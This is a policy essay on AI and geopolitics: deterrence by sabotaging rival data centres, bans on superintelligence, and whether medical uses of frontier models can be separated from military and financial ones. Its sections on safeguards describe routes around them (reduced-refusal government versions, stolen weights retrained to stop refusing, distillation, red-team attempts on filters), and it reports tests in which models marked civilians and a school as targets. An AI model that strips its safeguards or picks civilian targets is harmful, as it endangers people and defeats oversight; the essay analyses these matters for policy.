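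1. It spies on the developer's staff, phones and internal messages to find out what the project is for.
2. It sabotages the project in secret. Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI disappoints.
3. It attacks openly through computer networks, deleting code or disabling a data centre's cooling or power.
4. It strikes data centres or their power plants physically.
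5. It widens the conflict, attacking many data centres at once or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Ideally, the later steps never happen, because a state that expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance has little reason to attempt one. The scheme can start without a treaty, as long as each side understands its position. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already close to such an arrangement.

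They do think the standoff has to be maintained. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other, and AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also build the largest data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to a threat. The standoff is also meant to be temporary. A state that wanted the benefits of a more capable AI could lower the risk of sabotage by opening its project to inspection.

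### Where deterrence might fail

Deterrence requires some agreement about what would trigger an attack. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but a data centre that trains a general model to search for drugs looks much like one that trains a general model to plan wars, and the two models may be the same. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and so leave ordinary AI services alone. They also suggest that an AI inspector could read a project's code on site and report only whether the project was building a forbidden model. This might work once the states had defined "forbidden", but Hendrycks and colleagues do not define it, and they list setting thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution.

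States may also disagree about what they are deterring. Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not take threats about it seriously, and one who expects it next year may attack a rival over a routine AI product.

A state might also try to hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue convincingly that a large site would be hard to hide. Burying a giant data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be difficult to cool and even harder to expand later, and rivals would have years to sabotage the construction. Progress that comes from a better idea, run on chips the state already has, is much harder to detect. They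 focus mainly on chips because the computing power behind a model has a correlation above 95% with its benchmark results, but spies would still have to detect progress that comes from better ideas. They also urge developers to improve their information security against terrorists, which would keep out some of those spies.

Sabotage also needs a target, and there would be no single cooling system to attack if developers could one day train a dangerous AI on chips scattered across many ordinary buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might help, though they call the idea speculative. The scheme would then depend mainly on verification, and their main objection to a moratorium is that it lacks verification.

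The most serious risk is escalation to war. They reply that states should get better at cyberattacks, so that physical strikes are "likely unnecessary", and should keep data centres away from people. But training runs also fail by chance, so a victim may mistake quiet sabotage for a bug. This lowers the risk of retaliation, though the attack can't deter a state that doesn't know it happened. Deterrence then depends on a declared readiness to go further, including to physical strikes.

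It is unclear whether anyone would believe such a declaration. Ferguson cites Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because carrying it out risked Armageddon. A threat to bomb a data centre inside a nuclear-armed country has a milder version of the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear drives states towards attacking rivals before they become stronger. As evidence, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. However, the United States did not attack, and China went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

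Even a stable standoff would leave many kinds of political misuse possible. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries without overturning that balance. They propose sabotage to prevent a strategic monopoly. But if a superpower used a somewhat weaker AI to shut down a small neighbour's power grid, other superpowers might not respond, and the neighbour would probably be unable to sabotage the superpower's AI. Amodei similarly worries that if several powers held each other in check, each could still use its AI to repress its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

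### No one should build it

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023; current version March 2025), Aguirre proposes banning AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once, until someone can guarantee that it is secure. The ban would still allow "Tool AI", which people use and direct. A narrow system such as AlphaFold would presumably stay legal. How much the ban would sacrifice depends largely on whether such tools could deliver most of the cures that the banned systems might.

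His case against racing begins with a list of ways a race can end. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he counts four:

- the racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to
- one side wins and then stops the others
- the racers destroy each other's ability to race
- several sides reach superintelligence at about the same time

Aguirre thinks people who want to win the race to an obedient AGI underrate the need to stop their rivals, who will otherwise soon have one too. The rivals know this, and they are nuclear-armed states or companies inside such states. He agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that the rivals would turn to sabotage, but he expects it to end in a catastrophic war, because the attacks can stop only when the parties can no longer race or can no longer attack. If several sides reach superintelligence at about the same time, he expects either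 war or a loss of control, because racing leaves no time for careful work.

He concludes that no existing institution could develop such an AI without inviting immediate attack. Outsiders would reason that an AI beyond its owner's control threatens everyone and that an obedient one threatens all the owner's adversaries.

Keep The Future Human, the essay's website, lists measures that would enforce the ban. Governments would track the computing power that developers use, set hard caps on it through law and the chips themselves, and make developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm. Its summary notes that governments already limit nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans.

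Hendrycks and colleagues think such a halt would fail. Militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They call a treaty without verification or a threat of force "toothless". The record so far supports them. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter asking for a pause of only six months, but developers did not pause.

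Aguirre concedes that nobody can stop alone while the others race. Part of his answer is technical and depends on how well outsiders can monitor chips, and the other part concerns what governments want. *How to not build AGI* supposes a world where people have come to see AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting". For example, a general with a superhuman adviser would at first take its advice because it was good, and later because he could no longer follow the reasoning well enough to disagree. If this is how AGI would work, a government that secretly built one would lose power by doing so, and a ban would need much less policing.

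The argument about enforcement is therefore partly about whether AI can be controlled, but persuading governments of the danger might still not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind an enemy. A ban that relied on fear of the technology would work only if governments feared it more than they feared losing ground to a rival.

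### A joint project, or limits on both sides

A joint international project would let states share the AI without any one of them owning it. Supporters often compare it to CERN, the physics laboratory that many European states fund together. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in a joint project than in a national one.

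A joint project would address political misuse more directly than the other proposals. If several governments had to approve what the AI worked on, they could agree on cancer research and would probably block an invasion plan. They might also share any resulting medicines without attaching political conditions.

The members of a joint project would still have to stop outsiders from building a rival system. They would also have to stop each other from copying the model, since a member with a copy could leave and use it alone. And if the strongest members controlled the project, the rest of the world might see little difference between a joint AI and one controlled by a single superpower.

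Ferguson proposes a more modest approach, a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. His model is the Cold War, when the superpowers limited the growth of their arsenals and banned some tests but kept their weapons. Such an agreement is easier to imagine than a ban, but the precedent is slightly discouraging because the two sides came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, before most of those agreements existed. When Ferguson wrote, he saw little sign of an agreement on AI. The American government had just settled for asking some developers to submit powerful new models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

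### The danger may be overstated

All of these plans assume that an AI could give one state overwhelming power. Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for the position of people who don't expect this. On this view, AI will take over many tasks that people now do, faster and more cheaply, but states will remain and no military technology will let one of them defeat all the others. Amadori and colleagues attribute this view to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and François Chollet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the investor Marc Andreessen.

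Most of them expect slow progress. Ng thinks AGI is many decades away, and LeCun and Chollet think that enlarging today's kind of model will not produce it. Marcus doubted that AI was close to working as a scientist. They all said this before the laboratory results of 2026, which make Marcus's doubt look less justified.

But the position could hold even if progress is faster. Andreessen ranks AI with electricity and microchips in importance, and both of those transformed armies without letting one country rule the rest. Before an invention changes who wins wars, states have to manufacture it, fund it, train people to use it and change old habits, and rivals can copy it in the meantime. AI would then be one source of a state's strength among many. If this is right, the other plans could do real harm, because governments might sabotage each other's data centres, or give up a great deal of medical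 research, to prevent a monopoly that would not have happened anyway.

Political misuse could still be likely. Marcus himself warned that outsiders would use AI to affect elections, and that insiders would use it "to manipulate our markets and our political systems". Abuses like these need only a small, temporary advantage.

### The beliefs each view rests on

Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture and favour international limits on AI, so their classification serves their policy aims, but they support it with many quotations. Apart from the replacement doctrine, they identify a "dominance doctrine", which Aschenbrenner holds, and an "extinction doctrine". Supporters of these two doctrines largely agree that superintelligence may come soon and would be immensely powerful, but disagree about whether its builders could keep control of it. A supporter of the dominance doctrine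 who came to believe they could not would have to give up the case for racing.

The survey does not treat deterrence as a separate doctrine, and it quotes Hendrycks and colleagues in support of both the dominance and extinction doctrines. They do share beliefs with each. They think a superintelligence could give one state a monopoly on power, and that losing control is the likely result if AI research runs at full speed without people. They add the belief that rivals can find a dangerous project and disable it in time.

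People do not always fit a single doctrine. Amadori and colleagues place Amodei mainly with the dominance doctrine, but also quote his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, through the AI itself or through its misuse. They also count *Machines of Loving Grace* partly under replacement, because it describes a world where AI does most jobs and countries carry on. Someone with Amodei's estimate could support racing or a ban, depending on how dangerous they think a rival is.

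The table sets each view against the beliefs it needs.

| View | Will superintelligence come soon? | Could it let one state dominate? | Could its builders control it? | What else has to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies should lead | Probably, within years | Yes | Probably, given a margin of time | Elected governments misuse power less, and rivals cannot stop them first |
| Rivals should deter each other | Soon enough to plan for | Yes, unless rivals intervene | Probably not in an all-out race | Rivals can detect and disable a project without starting a war |
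| No one should build it | Yes, if the race continues | Only if it stayed obedient | No known method | States can enforce caps on computing power |
| States should build it together | Soon enough to plan for | Yes, so no single state should own it | Perhaps, with shared and careful work | Members can share control and keep others from building their own |
| The danger is overstated | Mostly no | No | Mostly yes | AI spreads slowly enough for rivals to adapt |

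## Can the medical use be supplied without the military and financial ones?

The organisers of a security conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for drugs, to give a talk on how people might misuse such software. The company's program invented molecules and scored them, marking down any that were likely to be toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed that penalty so that the program looked for toxic molecules instead. According to Tech Brew (2022), it was producing deadly designs in under six hours. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* puts the output at tens of thousands of molecules, all of them computer predictions.

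In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London, where one of the co-authors worked, describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies that use AI. Von Csefalvay argues in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the fear is unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. His objection is strongest for misuse by states, because a state with trained chemists can make known poisons without AI.

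Still, the experiment shows why the uses are hard to separate. A program can only avoid toxic molecules if it can predict toxicity, and anyone who controls the program can use the same predictions to find toxic molecules. But this program could do nothing outside chemistry.

### Supplying only narrow tools

One way to separate the uses is to give medical researchers narrow tools instead of a general model. Such tools help find drugs. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, report using AlphaFold's protein predictions to find a small molecule that blocks a human protein.

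Unlike the others, this separation holds no matter who owns the tool. AlphaFold, for example, has no filter that a government could switch off after seizing it.

The drawback of narrow tools is that people have to do everything the tools do not. In Anthropic's protein-design test, Claude ran the specialist models. A laboratory without a general model would need staff for that work and would probably move more slowly. Narrow tools also restrain a government only if it cannot get a general model as well. A health ministry that receives a protein predictor may belong to a government whose defence ministry has already bought a frontier model. Narrow tools would therefore have to replace general models everywhere, which is roughly what Aguirre proposes.

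A developer can also build a narrow product on top of a general model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests, gives Claude Security as an example. This product scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, which most customers cannot use directly. A drug-discovery service could work the same way, taking in a disease and returning candidate molecules. But whoever controlled the servers could still bypass the product and use the general model.

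### Leaving material out of training

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a general model by filtering its training text, for example to remove documents about weapons. It can also choose not to train the model in a particular skill.

Anthropic tried the second approach with Claude Opus 5 by deliberately not training it on cyber tasks, according to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. In one test, a model receives crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn them into working attacks. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 still succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, just over half, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 245 for Mythos 5.1. Leaving out the cyber training may explain some of the gap, although thezvi suspects that the Mythos models also do better because they are larger.

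thezvi thinks that this approach "won't work for long", and the next model in the line supports him. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document.

Military and financial skills are hard to remove from a general model because it can reach them by many routes. Much of what makes a model good at finding software flaws also makes it good at programming, and biologists need it to program. To keep a model from planning a military supply line, a developer would have to remove most of what it knows about transport, geography and scheduling, which would make it worse at running a clinical trial in forty hospitals. Finance has no small set of dangerous documents to remove, because the useful material is company accounts and economics.

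Omission may work better for specialist biology, where much of the knowledge is rare and hard to infer from other knowledge. It would still do little to stop a state, because a government could give the model records from its weapons laboratories and staff colleges, or train it further on them.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. After a model has learned from text, they train it further, rewarding it for refusing some requests and helping with others.

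This balance is difficult to get right. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it adds for customers. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often, but it refused malicious requests least often. Refusals can also vary greatly with how a request is framed.

Even a model that refused with perfect consistency would lack the information to recognise political misuse, because it has only the request and perhaps some documents, and the purpose depends on decisions made elsewhere. A state planning an attack and a state expecting one could ask about a neighbour's air defences in identical words. A request to forecast a currency might come from a pension fund or from an official who knows that sanctions are coming.

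### Filters on inputs and outputs

Filters are separate programs that watch a conversation and can stop it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how much depends on them. The two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Fable 5.1, the public version.

In Fable 5.1, cyber requests go through two checks. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags any that seem related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then checks the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5 handled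 some biology and chemistry requests in much the same way.

Attackers and defenders do some of the same work, so the filters have to allow some of it and block the rest. They allow Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. This is a sensible barrier to thieves and extortionists, but a weaker one to a state, which may have the source code of widely used software because it is public or because a supplier had to submit it for inspection.

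In medicine, the filters can block the research that people want from the AI. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Vaccine developers need virology, and every drug company needs toxicology, which Urbina and colleagues used to design toxic molecules. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) notes that organisations whose research is hindered can apply for looser limits through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

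The filters seem hard for ordinary attackers to beat. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards with more than 6,500 requests. It found no general method of getting past them and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic paid for these tests and wrote the account of them, but it also says that beating the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". An intelligence agency could spend years trying to beat them.

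A more basic limitation is that these filters cover only a few subjects. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5's safeguards address cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model, and that Anthropic designed the model for financial analysis, among other jobs. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for weapons risks found it very strong at logistics, which is not among the areas listed for Opus 5.5. For most trading and much military planning, nobody is trying to separate the uses with filters.

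### Access tiers

An access tier gives approved users abilities that the developer withholds from the public. The developer checks each applicant's identity and intended use, then relaxes some safeguards.

Approved biologists can get Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic plans to add it to a similar programme for cybersecurity. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that Mythos 5.1 is currently limited to certain American organisations. OpenAI likewise announced in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

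Vetting applicants is a better answer to the medical problem than a filter alone, because a vaccine laboratory can prove what it is. Vetting also works against most criminals, who would rather not identify themselves. But a developer can check an applicant's identity more easily than its purpose, and a state-owned research institute may apply honestly and then be ordered by its government to share its access.

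Governments also help run the access tiers. Axios reports that Anthropic worked with the US government to deploy Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, to a small group of companies that defend networks or run infrastructure. In this role, the government helps control access to a model that it might itself misuse.

### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how strict the safeguards need to be. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind.

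Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gives it the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1. The company found the model only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, which had weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would notice.

The evidence for that judgement is mixed. Biology experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which means that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for help at the level of a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams of general biologists did almost as well as teams with plant-disease specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist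 teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, MCNAIR notes that the finding depends on tests that take a lot of human work. These tests are slow to repeat, and small panels leave room for disagreement. One of the three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 0, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

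Several of these tests measure medical ability, and the crop exercise is a defensive task. For the automated tests of CB-2, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics on designing RNA sequences and on predicting how the shells of a virus used in gene therapy will behave. A model that gets better at gene therapy will therefore score closer to the weapons threshold. That may fairly reflect the science, but it means a developer cannot raise one ability while holding the other down.

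The thresholds also cover states less fully than they once did. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic threshold that referred to state weapons programmes. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a later change, which Anthropic calls a clarification, from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing world-leading specialists. The present wording can still apply to a state that lacks such specialists, but a state that employs them already has the capability CB-2 measures. The model would instead let that state work faster or run more projects at once.

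### How a government gets past the safeguards

Most of these measures are controls placed between the user and the model. Members of the public have to accept them, but a government can get a version of the model without them by contract, by law or by theft.

Contracts are the easiest route. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security customers, and said the models refuse less often when working with classified material. This is reasonable, since an intelligence analyst can hardly use a model that refuses to process secret documents. In a later risk report, Anthropic lists a Claude Gov model based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside a version of Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals". A developer can evidently make such versions from models it already has.

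Claude Gov refuses less often when handling secret documents, but that doesn't mean it never refuses, and Anthropic still held to two contractual limits in its dispute with the Pentagon. Claude Gov therefore doesn't show that a government can get anything it wants. However, the limits on a government version are whatever the government and the developer agree to, and the public cannot see whether they work.

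Developers also usually have a less restricted model they could hand over. They train a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and they turn off filters for outside testers. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, spent a week testing a pre-release model with the biology filter disabled. The model beat every human expert on SecureBio's tests of specialist knowledge. These are good practices, but they mean that a government demanding an unrestricted model by law would not have to wait for a developer to build one.

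A foreign government that cannot demand the model may try to steal it. If it copied the weights, it could run the model on its own computers without the developer's filters or identity checks. It could also train the model further so that it stopped refusing requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes model weight security among its protections, but a developer cannot publish such defences in much detail without weakening them. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the defences would stop a determined intelligence service.

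A state may not need the weights, because it could use a distillation attack, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 has a new protection that makes this harder, but it applies only to developer accounts opened since the end of August 2026. The filters would limit what a thief learned about cyberattacks, because a weaker model answers those questions. They would do much less to prevent the copying of skill in planning or trading.

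The table compares what each measure would still do in the hands of a government.

| Measure | If the government has its own version | If the government has a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Still limited to its field | Still limited to its field |
| Material left out of training | The government can supply its own | The same, if it has the experts |
| Trained refusals | The developer can reduce them on request | Further training can remove them |
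| Filters | They block what the contract says they block | They stay behind on the developer's servers |
| Access tier | The government is in the highest tier | Nobody checks |
| Secure storage | Irrelevant if the government runs its own copy | It has already failed |

Separation therefore protects against criminals far better than against states. It protects least against the government that hosts the developer, because that government can use all three routes, two of them legally.

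### What the developer can still do

Defenders of separation can reply that a government could use its version of the model without keeping a copy. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor use and cut it off, which are the powers OpenAI relies on in its Pentagon contract. The developer would probably notice if someone using a health ministry's account began asking about radar stations. A narrow product would make this easier, since a request about radar stations would not fit its input form.

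The reply is convincing when applied to foreign governments. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI has cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. None of them can easily order an American company to unlock a model on servers in the United States. Hosted access could give such governments the medical benefits while the developer withheld much of the military and financial use.

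But this gives the American government some power over its allies' medicine. If hospitals in another country came to depend on an AI in Virginia, Washington could threaten to have it switched off. Filters on weapons research would not prevent this coercion, because it would rely on the medical use itself.

Hosted access is a weaker safeguard against the developer's own government, because the developer may see little of classified work and may need permission to change the model. Broadband Breakfast reports that in October 2026 OpenAI wrote to California's governor in support of requiring "effective shutdown controls" and yearly independent audits. Such a rule might preserve the technical means of stopping a model, but a state auditor could hardly inspect a secret federal system, and the company would still have to be willing to cut off its own government.

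The developer therefore has real power, but mostly to delay misuse and make it visible. If staff outside the government have to run the model, a few of them will know about an improper use and may object. This safeguard is worth having because the government would otherwise hold its own copy, and no outsider would see how it was used.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody has yet measured how much less useful the separated versions are for medicine. A good test would give similar research teams the same disease to work on, some with narrow tools, some with a filtered general model and some with an unfiltered one, and compare their findings after a year. If the teams with narrow tools did nearly as well as those with the unfiltered model, governments and developers could supply the narrow tools with little loss to medicine. A large difference would mean that the separation harms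 patients, and pressure to loosen it would grow, as it already has for Fable 5.

To judge how well omitting a subject from training works, researchers could measure how long someone with the weights would need to restore the missing ability. They could train two models that differ only in that subject and give the one without it to a well-funded team with its own experts. If the team needed years, the method would work against many states, but if it needed a week, the method would protect only against people who cannot get the weights. Developers would also have to let testers with something like a state's resources try to steal a model, including by recruiting staff, and report how often the testers succeeded.

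The developer's power to intervene is harder to test in advance. Publishing the differences between the public and government versions would at least show which refusals the government version lacks. The strongest evidence would be a case where a developer noticed its own government misusing a hosted model and cut off that use, and the government could not simply restore it or buy the same ability from a competitor.

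## Would such an AI win wars?

If a government can get an AI without its safeguards, the danger depends on how much the AI would help in a war. So far, AI has mostly made military work faster, by helping analysts find targets, engineers write guidance software and staff officers get through reports. Any army would want this help, but a state could have it and still lose to a determined opponent. To dictate terms to the whole world, a state would also have to disarm every nuclear rival, which is much harder.

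### Intelligence and targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the paper, the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

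It is unclear how much of this speed came from Claude, because Maven already automated much of the work. Van Roo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill* divides targeting into six steps: identify objects, locate them, filter out unlawful targets, prioritise the rest, assign them to units, and fire. By 2024, Maven could perform four of these, partly with image-recognition models trained on at least four million labelled military objects. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts, a smaller role than Kane and Chaudhry describe. Both accounts could be true if Claude was added to an older system and mainly sped up the reading and sorting.

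Controlled tests give a clearer measure of what a language model adds. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how well models could work out, without searching the internet, where 6,000 social-media photographs were taken. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km, which is small enough to find a person's city but far too large to aim a missile. The top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street views, have a median error of 151 km on a similar task. In another test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to work out which accounts belonged to the same person from 37,000 words of invented posts. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read them.

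A list of targets is of little use without the means to hit them. The United States had aircraft, munitions, satellites, nearby bases and crews who had trained together for years. A small country with the same model might produce an equally good list but be unable to attack most of the targets on it.

The speed also leaves less time for checking. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so each target may have received much more time than that, but RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine, because a language model's recommendations are articulate and come with precise coordinates.

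### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that American investigators found two central failures. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and its computer systems did not share information. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* cites a Bloomberg report that outdated intelligence and too much reliance on Maven also played a part. In November a Pentagon official still declined to discuss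 the strike because of an ongoing investigation. It is not publicly known whether Claude or any other model proposed the school as a target, or what the officer who approved the strike saw.

Old data and a missed note can cause such a mistake without any AI. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because analysts had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military agency. But people are less likely to catch such mistakes when they review hundreds of targets a day. A more intelligent model might have caught the mistake, but only if someone had connected the model to the system that held the note.

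### What the Vals tests measured

In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested whether commercial models would pick military targets in images. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the models usually complied and often picked civilians. The first test used computer-generated scenes resembling the war in Ukraine, shown as if filmed from three kinds of drone. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and Albeu report the results below, which are for plain requests with no cover story.

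| Model | Developer | Responses that marked at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

Opus 5.5 also marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians.

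Vals also showed the models real satellite images of Minab, some as recent as 2025, and asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. Opus 5.5 chose the school 22 times, while OpenAI's models never chose it, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

The Vals test does not show that Claude chose the school in February. Opus 5.5 came out months after the strike, and the models in the test had only images, with no analysts' notes, lawyers or commanders. The Pentagon also has government versions that Vals could not test. Anthropic says the test measures image recognition, not competence in a real operation, and that such uses break its rules. Vals says the models are still too slow to guide a drone in combat.

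The tests show that a model can be quick to find objects but poor at telling which ones an army may lawfully attack. They also suggest that a developer can change how readily its models mark targets within a year. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target in 6% of the satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. The researchers link the change to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

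Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the public dispute over fully autonomous weapons distracts from tools that help people select and rank targets. The Iran campaign supports this argument, since a person can approve every strike and still rely heavily on a machine's list of targets.

### Cyber attack

Skill at breaking into software is probably the easiest military ability for a state to get from a general model, because the model needs no factory to use it. But an attack on a military network takes many more steps than the Firefox attacks in Anthropic's tests. The intruder has to get in, move between machines unnoticed and reach something that matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far models can get on mock networks called cyber ranges. Success on a range shows that a model can link the steps together, but not that it would get past defenders who know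 the network and can disconnect parts of it.

An attacker also needs access to the enemy's systems. Air-defence computers may not be connected to the internet, so a spy might have to plant a device or tamper with a supplier's product long before the war. The attack might work only once, because the victim would then repair the flaw.

Its effects may not last either. Shutting down enemy radar for an hour helps a great deal if aircraft are ready to cross the border in that hour, but otherwise the enemy restarts the radar. The defender can also use AI to find and repair flaws in its own systems. A state would therefore gain most if it took the lead in AI suddenly, before rivals had time to repair their old systems.

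### Weapons research, drones and supplies

Anthropic also tested whether models could do part of a weapons engineer's job. Each model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, using a camera and motion sensors but no satellite navigation. The model could study the flight record and improve its code between launches. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. The rate fell to 47% when the vehicle was moving and to 8% when it was a drab colour. No model consistently hit camouflaged or evading vehicles. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of 540 launches, while Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from the same company, did so on 0.7%.

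The improvement from one model to the next matters more here than the absolute rates, because an enemy will usually camouflage its vehicles. Anthropic admits that simulation cannot replace tests on real hardware, and that access to materials and manufacturing remains an important constraint. Even if an AI designed an excellent drone in a day, its users would still have to wait for motors, explosives and test flights.

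Some of these systems already exist as prototypes. According to TechSpot, the startup Scout AI demonstrated a system that found and destroyed a target in a closed military test in California. A person entered a command, a large model planned the mission, and smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones carried it out. One successful demonstration is weak evidence of how reliable the system would be in battle.

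Powerful AI could change who benefits from cheap drones. Today an army usually needs roughly one pilot for each drone. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* suggests that one operator might direct a swarm in ordinary language. A state short of soldiers would then have less trouble finding pilots, but it would need enough factories to replace lost drones, and the drones would have to withstand jamming. If both sides had swarms, production speed might matter more than the quality of the AI model.

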